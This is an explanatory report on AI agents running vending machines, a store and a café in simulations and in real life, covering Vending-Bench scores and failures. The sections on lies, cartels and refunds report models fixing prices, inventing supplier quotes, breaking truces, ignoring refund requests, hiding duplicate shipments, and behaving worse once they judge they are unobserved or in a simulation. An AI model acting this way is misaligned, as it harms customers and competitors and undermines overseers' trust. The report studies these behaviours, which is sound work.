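# Why AI agents do well on short-term optimisation and fail under unexpected real-world conditions

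## What an AI agent is, and what it means to run a business over time

AI agents are language models that can act through software, for instance by searching the web, sending messages or changing prices. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation firm Andon Labs put one in charge of a small self-checkout shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent quickly found suppliers for unusual goods that staff requested and reordered stock that was running low, but the shop lost money.

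### The loop and the harness

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes an agent as a program that lets a language model act autonomously to complete a task. Backlund and Petersson run Andon Labs, and Vending-Bench is their simulated vending-machine business. In its simplest form, the program is a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next call. A tool is any function, such as searching the web or sending an email, that the model can trigger by writing a request in a fixed format.

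Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts without a person approving each step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* also distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers set the sequence of steps and the model only fills them in. A shop could restock cola with a workflow that orders forty cans from the usual wholesaler whenever fewer than ten remain. That would work until the wholesaler stopped selling cola. An agent follows no fixed sequence, so it can look for another wholesaler, but it can also go wrong in ways nobody programmed.

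A language model by itself only produces text. The software that turns that text into actions is called the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the harness narrowly, as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the right place. Many people also include the instructions, the tools, the memory store, the reminders and any supervising agents. The broader definition is more useful for shops, because a weak search tool or a vague instruction can make a business fail, just as a weak model can.

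### One restocking decision

Suppose a vending machine is running out of cola. In Vending-Bench the agent would deal with it roughly as follows.

In the morning the harness sends the model a block of text containing its instructions, the recent history of the run, and notice of what customers bought and any new email. The model can't see the machine, so it has to write a request for the inventory to find out how many cans are left. The harness carries out the request and adds the answer (say, "cola: 4") to the history as a line of text. Anthropic calls such results "ground truth" from the environment and describes them as crucial in its guide to agents, because the agent has nothing else to check its progress against.

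Next the agent needs a supplier. The model writes a search query, and the harness passes it to a search engine and returns the results. The model picks a wholesaler's email address from them and writes to ask what the wholesaler stocks. The reply comes the next day. To place the order, the agent must send an email with the products, quantities, delivery address, and an account number that the wholesaler can charge. Once it has sent this, its only evidence of the order is its own email, and the stock count is still four.

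The agent then waits a few days for the delivery. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and a separate tool skips to the next morning. While it waits, the agent reads other mail, checks its cash and deals with other products, and all of this is added to its history after the cola order.

Once an email reports that the cola is in storage, somebody has to carry the cans to the machine. In Vending-Bench, a sub-agent does this. It is a second agent with its own tools for stocking the machine, collecting cash and setting prices, and it stands in for the human or robot who would do the physical work. The main agent sends it written instructions and can question it afterwards about what it did. In Project Vend, Andon Labs employees carried the stock, and the agent changed prices itself through the checkout system.

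Setting the price completes the round, but the agent has no evidence yet of whether the price was good. That evidence arrives over the following days, mixed with the effects of weekends and weather.

None of these steps is hard. The agent is more likely to fail at carrying information from one step to the next. On Wednesday, for example, it has to account for the forty cans already on the way, or it will order forty more.

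### What the model can read, and what it has to look up

The context window is the text that a model can read at one time, measured in tokens, which are word fragments. A model running in a loop has no other record of earlier calls, so if Monday's order is missing from the text that the harness supplies, the model makes Wednesday's decisions as if the order had never been placed. In most of their experiments, Backlund and Petersson had the harness supply the last 30,000 tokens of history, perhaps 20,000 English words, and leave out everything older.

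Instead of cutting off the oldest part of a history, the model can replace the full text with a summary, or the harness can remove only selected items, such as old tool results. Anthropic points out that all of these methods involve deciding what to keep, and that it is difficult to know which tokens later turns will need. For example, a delivery date may seem unimportant, but the agent will need it if the delivery doesn't arrive.

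The usual remedy is external memory, meaning notes, files or databases outside the context window that the agent writes to and later searches. Vending-Bench provides a scratchpad for free text, a store of labelled entries, and a database that retrieves notes by similarity of meaning. The Project Vend agent had tools for keeping notes on matters such as balances and projected cash flow, because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed its context window. For long programming jobs, Anthropic has similarly had an agent leave structured notes for the next working session.

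A harness can go further and keep a permanent log of every event, from which the model can retrieve any part. But the agent still has to search the log, and the text the model is currently working from may contain no hint that there is anything to find.

Backlund and Petersson built their simulator to test what they call long-term coherence. For a shop, this means that decisions stay consistent with the goal, past actions and the true state of the business over a long run. Coherence depends heavily on memory, but an agent could have all the facts available and still drift from its goal.

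### Bounded tasks and continuous operation

Short-term optimisation means improving a stated measure on a task that has a definite end and gives results soon after the agent acts. Programming is the clearest example. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) describes coding agents as brute force tools for finding solutions, if someone can reduce the problem to a clear goal. Anthropic says code suits agents because automated tests can verify a solution, the agent can use the test results to try again, the problem has a definite structure, and quality can be measured objectively. Its engineers still want a human to review the code, since code that passes the tests may not fit the larger system.

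Keeping a business going is a different job from answering a question about how to run one. Petersson (2026) starts from this distinction in *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk with the same title as the paper. One difference is the timing of feedback. A failed software test can appear within seconds and often points to the faulty line of code, whereas a bad price shows up as a slow week, which could equally be due to rain, the product or an earlier decision about what to stock.

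Mistakes are also harder to undo. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file, so a coding agent can try things with less risk. The shop's agent cannot unsend a payment, and if it has promised a customer too low a price, it must either lose money or break its word. Software changes cannot always be undone either. Verdict's *When AI agents go spectacularly wrong* describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted data from a live database during a freeze on changes. In a simulated shop, the agent cannot reverse an order within a run, but researchers can restart the whole year, which is impossible in a real shop. The headline score on Vending-Bench 2, the newer version of the simulator, is an average of five runs.

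The simulator also determines what can happen to the business. It is a program that generates the agent's customers, suppliers and events, using rules its designers wrote or the help of other language models. In the original Vending-Bench, a formula determines daily sales and a language model writes the suppliers' emails. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries among the newer version's additions. Suppliers can also go out of business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and Andon Labs based such complications on its experience with real machines.

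Such additions make the list of possible events longer, but it is still finite. A language model playing a supplier can write almost anything, but its messages can only affect whether the goods arrive and how much they cost. The fridge, for example, never loses power unless a designer adds power cuts to the simulation.

An agent that moves from a simulator to a real shop therefore faces a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. The shift may be harmless, for example if every real supplier behaves like some simulated one. But nobody can measure it in advance, because the events that matter most are the ones the designers did not think of.

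Finally, a business deals with people who have their own aims. A real customer may want a discount, and an employee may want Saturday off. Customers in the original Vending-Bench respond to price, variety, weather and the day of the week, but they never haggle. In Vending-Bench 2, suppliers try to exploit the agent, and the "Arena" mode puts rival agents at the same location. A task can involve people and still have a clear end. Anthropic considers customer support well suited to agents because each case ends in a resolution that a company can count. A shop, however, deals with the same customers repeatedly, and one who gets a discount may tell colleagues how to get it too.

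### Three contrasts that people run together

Comparisons between benchmark scores and real shops tend to mix up how long a task lasts, whether it is simulated or real, and whether it is digital or physical. Any of these can vary without the others.

AI Engineer (2026), the website of an engineering conference, reproduces a slide on which Andon Labs compares the length of benchmarks in turns, which are roughly passes through the loop. Several tests of office work and tool use take about 10 turns, typical tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro take 75, and Vending-Bench 2 takes 2,000. Andon Labs has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the difference would still be large if its counts were somewhat generous. Vending-Bench 2 is entirely simulated, so an agent may fail there because the run is long, but not because of a problem with real equipment such as a fridge.

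A long-running business can also be real and almost entirely digital. Verdict describes radio stations that Andon Labs handed to four AI models, each with a budget and the goal of making money. The agents chose the music and responded to listeners, and had no shelves to stock. Physical work doesn't have to involve running anything for months. AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* lists Butter-Bench, a set of robot delivery tasks in household settings, among the company's tests.

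The real shops operate over long periods and sell physical goods, which the agents running them cannot handle themselves. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the agents make all the business decisions for its vending machines, while the company's staff may restock them on request, for a fee. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, with two human employees. In arrangements like these, the agent relies on people for much of what it can learn about its own shelves. Real shops can also be partly simulated. In Project Vend, the email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent.

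Suppose a real shop runs out of cola while the agent keeps promising it to customers. The order may have dropped out of the agent's context window, which could also happen in a long simulation. The supplier may have sent a different product under the same name, which no designer had included in the tests. Or someone may have left the box beside the wrong fridge and told no one. Comparing Vending-Bench with Project Vend cannot by itself show which explanation is right, because the move to the office changed the customers, the suppliers and the physical work all at once. A failure that already occurs in the simulator is easier to explain, because it can happen without real customers or physical work.

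## Running a shop in simulation

### The rules of the first Vending-Bench

The first version of Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, gives the agent $500 and a vending machine with six slots for small items and six for large ones. The agent pays a daily fee of $2 for the machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time.

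If the agent writes to a real wholesaler's email address, the simulator replies without contacting the company. It looks up what the company sells and has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a realistic answer.

The sales formula starts from three numbers that GPT-4o picks for each product and the simulator stores and reuses: a reference price, the base sales per day, and the price elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers react to a change in price. Once a day the simulator then calculates roughly this for every product in the machine:

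expected sales = base sales × price effect × day of the week × month × weather × variety

The price effect depends on the elasticity and on the percentage difference between the agent's price and the reference price. The variety term raises sales for a good mix of products and lowers them, by at most half, for too many. Finally, the simulator adds random noise, rounds the result and caps it at the number of items in the machine.

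Suppose cola has a reference price of $2, base sales of ten cans a day and an elasticity of −1.5, and the agent charges $2.40. That is 20% above the reference price, so in the simplest version of the rule sales fall by 30%, to seven cans. If each can costs the agent $1, it makes $9.80 a day instead of the $10 it would have made at $2. The agent isn't shown the formula, so it has to work out whether $2.40 was a mistake from results such as seven cans sold on a wet Saturday.

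The final score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash, the cash still in the machine and its unsold stock at the wholesale price. Agents that ordered too much therefore still got credit for the goods they hadn't sold. In the most successful run, the agent kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low, although it had plenty in storage. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one finished with more than the original $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth.

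### Results from February 2025

All of these models are now old, so their scores are mainly useful as history. Each model ran five times.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 473 |
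| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Results varied widely, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that ranked first, increased its net worth in three of five runs and sold nothing in its worst. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, averaged $572 because one run went well, while the other four failed within a few days without a sale. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human but charged too little for them.

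Performance tended to decline even in the better runs. The agents used their tools less as the months passed, especially after about day 120. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, with Sonnet stopping after 102 days, about four fifths of the way through. For stretches, o3-mini neither restocked nor wrote to suppliers, and skipped from one morning to the next while the fee reduced its balance.

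Backlund and Petersson varied the daily fee in runs with GPT-4o mini. With a fee of $5, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee didn't increase sales either, because the agent got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day.

The human baseline of $844 comes from one person, who spent five hours doing the same task as the models through a chat interface. The person had no prior knowledge of the task and got the same instructions as the models. The person haggled over prices, bought a wide range of products to see what sold, and kept supplier addresses and account numbers in the scratchpad, but didn't notice that sales rose on certain days, a pattern Sonnet identified in its best run.

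The human baseline is weak because it comes from a single attempt, so the human's "worst run" is also the average. The claim that people would be more consistent than the models depends partly on the participant's own view that they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt. The human also covered only 67 simulated days in five hours, whereas o3-mini reached day 222. Still, the human was selling until the end, which no model managed on average.

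### How the early runs broke down

The failures usually began when an agent misjudged when a delivery would arrive. After placing an order, the agent got an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told its sub-agent to stock the machine. But deliveries could come later in the day, so the sub-agent found nothing in storage and reported an error. The agents then looked for some bigger problem to explain the error, whereas a person would probably have waited for the delivery notice or checked again in the afternoon.

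Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, is the best-known example. After the delivery mix-up, the agent also misread the rules as saying that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives, and announced that the business was closed. Then it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. It counted $24 in stolen funds. When the harness kept prompting it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement.

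Other models reacted differently to the same kind of mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of cheating it. It sent daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the harness couldn't carry out, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation stopped. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

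Agents rarely recovered. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure around message 245, then spent hundreds of messages asking for something else to do and writing a story about itself. After message 1,000, it reread an old delivery email and found that the date was later than its attempt to restock. It then stocked the machine and made some sales.

These failures happened without an unusual event or a hostile customer. The agent was wrong about what it had in stock, and one more inventory check would usually have corrected the mistake. A longer memory would not necessarily have helped, since GPT-4o mini did worse when the harness let it read more of its history.

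### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs replaced the simulator in November 2025. The starting cash and daily fee stayed the same, but a run now covers a full year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance. Unsold stock counts for nothing, which removes the reward for hoarding. Andon Labs tells the agent in its instructions that it will be judged solely on this balance, which gives it a clear target to optimise.

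Hostile suppliers and unreliable deliveries make the business harder to run. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they advertised, and the agent has to bargain even with the honest ones. Customers may also demand a refund at any time. However, the agent gets better tools for notes and reminders.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, adds details from the instructions. The agent can read 69,000 tokens at a time, more than twice the original limit, and the harness automatically trims longer histories. Payments are irreversible. The agent pays $100 for every million tokens it writes, so thinking at length reduces its profit.

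The table below gives average final balances for single-player runs, roughly in the order the models appeared. The Gemini 3 Pro score comes from Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The rest come from Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers the newest models. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI the GPT models, Google the Gemini models and xAI the Grok models.

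| Model | Average final balance | Margin on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
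| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |

The best score in this simulator has nearly tripled in ten months. Andon Labs reports that the top models find or negotiate good purchase prices and use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, with no sign of getting worse. The steady tool use is a big change from early 2025, when even the best agents tended to stop working after a few months.

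Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. Opus 5 set a record in July 2026, but it beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, and both models' margins of error are over $1,000. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is much larger than that. Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 finished slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder from the previous autumn.

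The $11,182 is the single-player score. It appears on Andon Labs' single-player leaderboard, and Andon Labs uses it again in September when comparing models that ran on their own. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) wrongly presents it as the result of a competition between several agents. TechFeed, a Japanese-language technology site, gives separate figures for the competition in July. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about $3,200.

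Epoch AI compares the scores with roughly $63,000 a year, which is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong strategy could earn, not the result of a person running the machine for a year. From this comparison, Epoch AI concludes that even the top models achieve a small fraction of skilled-human performance. To reach $63,000, the agent would need a profit of about $170 a day, while Astra averaged about $41. Astra may well be missing most of the available profit, but that doesn't show that a skilled person would do better under the same conditions, without knowing the demand formula or which suppliers are honest. The old human score of $844 doesn't show this either, because it covers 67 days under easier rules.

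### Why Opus 4.8 did worse

The clearest setback came in May 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse than the Opus and Sonnet models before it. In September it was not among the top ten on the leaderboard, where tenth place was $7,343.

Opus 4.8 lost much of its money to fraud. It sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership", which is more than Opus 4.6 earned on average in a year. It was also weaker at ordinary trade. It agreed to pay suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty, while Opus 4.7 kept its own stocked. When agents compete with each other, customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, but Opus 4.8 priced a Coke far above its rivals. It didn't lower the price when sales stopped, and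 justified this in its notes as "premium positioning".

In a typical run, it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times and created a dozen overlapping files of notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization.

The result surprised Andon Labs, so it ran the model again at a lower reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much reasoning the model writes before acting. The scores improved a lot. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, which filled its context window faster. The harness had to compact the history, replacing it with a shorter version, more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot more as a result. The bill for output tokens may also have hurt its results.

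This explanation is plausible, but it can account for only part of the fall, because Opus 4.8 was still behind Opus 4.7 at the lower setting. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), another Anthropic model finished well below Opus 4.7 at every level of effort, and changing the level made little difference. Some of the weakness was probably in judgement, such as deciding whom to trust and when to cut a price.

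### Lies, cartels and refunds

In Vending-Bench Arena, the mode with rival agents, the agents can send each other emails, goods and money, and the simulator scores each one separately. According to TechFeed, the agents in the July round knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because each had a human name.

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had already organised a price cartel in the simulation, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals desperate for stock. Andon Labs found deceptive or power-seeking conduct in Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview too. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often, and Andon Labs found no other deception of the kind it had seen in the earlier models.

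Most of the old behaviour returned with Opus 5. TechRepublic reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke eleven truces with rival agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products among the competitors. It proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games.

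Opus 5 also ignored most refund requests. Over six Arena runs, it paid customers a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens, and that there was no clear penalty for doing so.

The later models have different faults. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but continued to lie to suppliers. In one case it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. Its current supplier had refused its request for the $1.00 price, but the new supplier matched it. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that suppliers had failed to charge for.

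Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. This excludes cases where a model simply misremembers a price, which happens often.

### What the simulator leaves out of the bill

If the $655 in refunds covers the same six runs, GPT-5.6 Sol refunded about $109 per run and Opus 5 about $1.40. The difference is roughly 1.5% of what either agent had at the end. Opus 5 gained almost nothing by ignoring its customers, and it lost the competition to GPT-5.6 Sol.

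A real shop might lose a lot more than $109. Customers who don't get their money back can stop buying, warn their colleagues or dispute the payment with their bank. When Andon Labs describes demand in Vending-Bench 2, it mentions price, weather, season and day of the week, but not how the agent has treated earlier customers. If bad treatment has no effect on later sales, ignoring refund emails is the best strategy in the simulator, and an agent that discovers this could wrongly learn that it is also the best strategy in a real shop.

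Cartels carry little risk for a similar reason. TechRepublic reports that when agents in the Arena complain to management, they always get the same automatic reply, which says that management may or may not act. Management never acted on a complaint. A real shopkeeper who fixes prices risks an investigation and a fine, which may come years later. A simulation that stops after twelve months could leave out most of that cost even if its designers wanted to include it.

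Lying to suppliers is a less clear case, because many real buyers bluff about competing offers and some get away with it. But a real wholesaler may ask to see the other quote, or hear from the competitor what the buyer really paid. In Vending-Bench, how well an invented price works depends on how a simulated supplier responds to a claim it can't check, so a high score may partly reflect skill at persuading simulated suppliers.

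The simulator also leaves out some ordinary expenses. The agent pays for its stock, the machine and its own tokens, but the published rules don't mention wages for the person who restocks the machine. At $20 for one hour a day, those wages would come to $7,300 a year, nearly all of Opus 4.6's profit. The real cost of running the models is smaller. Andon Labs puts the fees for a simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with Astra.

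An agent can do very well in Vending-Bench without cheating. Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs says that it never lied. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to its suppliers. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but its losses to scams and its empty machine explain the lower earnings well enough. However, the score barely distinguishes honest agents from dishonest ones.

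The models also often realise that they are in a simulation, which makes it hard to know how badly they would behave outside one. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 wondered whether other agents would report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed it, and raised its drink prices by about 34%. These models might be more careful with real people, but in the cases Andon Labs looked at, when Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to do so for fear of punishment. An agent that reasons like this could behave just as badly in a real shop if it thought nobody would find out.

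### Other simulated businesses

Several newer benchmarks deal with particular weaknesses of Vending-Bench, which makes them a useful check on its results.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) addresses the problem of simulated suppliers that are too easily persuaded. Its agent runs an online shop for a simulated year, with products, suppliers and a calendar from a real e-commerce platform. Fixed rules decide every price, concession and refusal, and a language model only puts these decisions into words. An agent therefore can't get a better price by swaying the language model with a sad story. The rules also make results easier to compare, because two agents that make the same offer get the same answer. Eighteen models ran the shop five times each. The benchmark measured six abilities as well as total assets at the end of the year, and no model was strong on all seven measures.

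Another limitation is that customers in the original Vending-Bench never really change. The simulator stores each product's elasticity and reference price, so apart from the effects of weather, season and noise, what the agent learns about cola in spring is still true in autumn. *MerchantBench* (2026) takes its demand from real e-commerce data, where buying patterns shift over time. Like Vending-Bench, it has the agent run the same shop continuously, and the agent learns how each order turned out only after a delay. The agent therefore has to notice when a strategy has stopped working.

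*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on running a simulated startup, rather than a shop, for a year, starting with $200,000. The agent manages employees and chooses which contracts to accept, although some clients are hostile and it can't see everything that matters. The payroll keeps growing, so a poor choice early on leaves less money to survive the next one. This is harsher than running a vending machine with a fixed fee of $2 a day. Twelve models were tested three times each, and only three consistently finished with more money than they started with. Opus 4.6 came first with an average of $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5, an open-weight model, which made $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the running cost.

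Three runs per model is a small sample, and stronger models have come out since April 2026. But the result fits the Vending-Bench scores from the same period, when Opus 4.6 also made a good profit. It also shows how much an agent's success depends on the kind of business. If a vending machine sells nothing for a week, the agent loses $14 in fees and can start again the next week. In the startup, He and colleagues found that even leading models failed by running too many things in parallel while still having to pay salaries.

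## Running real shops: set-up and financial results

An agent was running a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office by the end of March 2025, about a month after Backlund and Petersson published the first Vending-Bench results. Anthropic and Andon Labs later added machines in other offices and in a newsroom, and in April 2026 Andon Labs opened its own store and café. The starting money rose from about $1,000 for the office shop to $100,000 for the store. The store and café had ordinary costs, such as rent and wages, that the Vending-Bench simulator leaves out.

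### The shop in Anthropic's office

The first shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Its agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic told Claudius it could sell more than the usual office snacks and drinks.

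The shop's net value fell from about $1,000 to below $800, according to Anthropic's chart. The steepest drop came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and the agent quoted prices without checking its costs.

The sums were small enough for single decisions to matter. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. That sale would have cut the roughly $200 loss by $85. The agent raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also gave many customers discounts, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

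The agent made some good decisions. When an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual goods, it set up a service to do so, which lowers the risk of buying things nobody wants. It also refused to order sensitive items. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the agent to run an office vending business, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of its failures.

Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that none of the agents running its machines had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The agents used their tools and handled smaller tasks well, but struggled with long-term planning and general judgement.

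### More offices and a newsroom

Anthropic's December follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much healthier business. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools, stricter procedures and a second agent as its manager. It had a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. As this phase went on, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

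Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations, so one good site could hide losses at another. In one message, the managing agent reported $408.75 of revenue for one day, about twice the target, and $2,649.20 so far towards a quarterly target of $15,000. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80. This small error is a reason to be careful with figures that agents give for their own businesses.

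People still did a lot of the work. The agent could not pay for anything itself, so a human checked each purchase. Employees stocked the shelves, delivered goods and got the agents out of bad deals. Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine to put logos on tungsten cubes, which made it easier to sell some of them at a profit. If Andon Labs, rather than the shop, paid for the machine, the profit on the cubes doesn't account for its cost.

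Anthropic says it also helped that its employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. Some of the improvement may have come from easier customers, as well as from the new models and tools.

In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* to reach less familiar customers. Anthropic let the reporters test both the original set-up and the improved one. The agent ordered stock and set prices to make a profit, but people quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). The newspaper reported a loss of hundreds of dollars. Because the reporters were trying to break the system, the loss is weak evidence of how the agent would do with ordinary customers, but it does show that the profitable set-up still depended on how customers behaved.

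### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Market, a much bigger commitment, opened on 10 April 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays reporting by the *New York Times*. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 into the store's account, and gave the agent, Luna, a debit card. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its task was to run the store and make a profit.

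The budget would cover just over thirteen months of rent and nothing else. Over the full lease, the rent comes to $270,000.

Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares Luna's role to a chief executive's, since it decides what to sell and how much to charge. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Luna found painters and other contractors on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also applied for a loan and designed a logo, a plain smiling face printed on shirts and mugs, although some of the prints came out as little more than circles.

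The agent, Luna, posted job advertisements, interviewed candidates and hired two people. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves. They earn $22 to $24 an hour, without health insurance, and take instructions from Luna over Slack, but legally they work for Andon Labs. Fortune (2026) reports that the company guarantees their pay and that its staff handle the wages when Luna cancels a shift. Andon Labs also obtained the store's permits itself.

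Luna's own post, *On Running a Real Business*, gives a favourable account of the first thirteen days. It reports growing revenue, a book club, contacts with local artists and several consignment deals. Under these deals, the shop pays the artist only after an item sells, so it can fill its shelves cheaply.

Visitors were less impressed by the stock. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, a few games and books, and many candles. Nothing had a price tag, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna for prices. A mug cost $28 and a bar of soap $10. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff but put them on sale in the shop. Errors in the work schedule closed the store for several days.

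By late April the store had lost about $13,000, and Luna estimated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. That estimate looks low if it refers to sales. Andon Market's home page lists 56 opening hours a week. With one clerk present at a time, wages come to about $5,300 to $5,800 a month, which brings rent and wages together to about $430 a day. Daily sales of $500 would leave only $70 for the goods, electricity and the agent's own running costs. If the goods cost half their sale price, the store would need sales of about $860 a day to cover goods, rent and wages. Luna's estimate makes more sense if the $500 is what remains after paying for the goods.

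Luna predicted that it would make a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely. They were counting on better models, which they planned to install during the lease.

In August, Luna dismissed an employee for the first time. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written.

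### Andon Café in Stockholm

AP (2026) reports that the café opened in mid-April, and Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) gives the date as 18 April. Its agent, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

Mona did well at getting the café open. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It also advertised for staff on LinkedIn. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates, and Mona chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. According to Fortune, the café also passed a Swedish labour inspection.

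Like programming tasks, these had a clear end and a result Mona could soon check, such as whether a permit had arrived. Deciding how much bread to order had no clear end, and Mona did it badly, ordering too much on some days and missing the deadline on others. Grzelczak told AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit" (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). Some purchases were useless, such as 120 eggs for a café without a stove (Willison, 2026).

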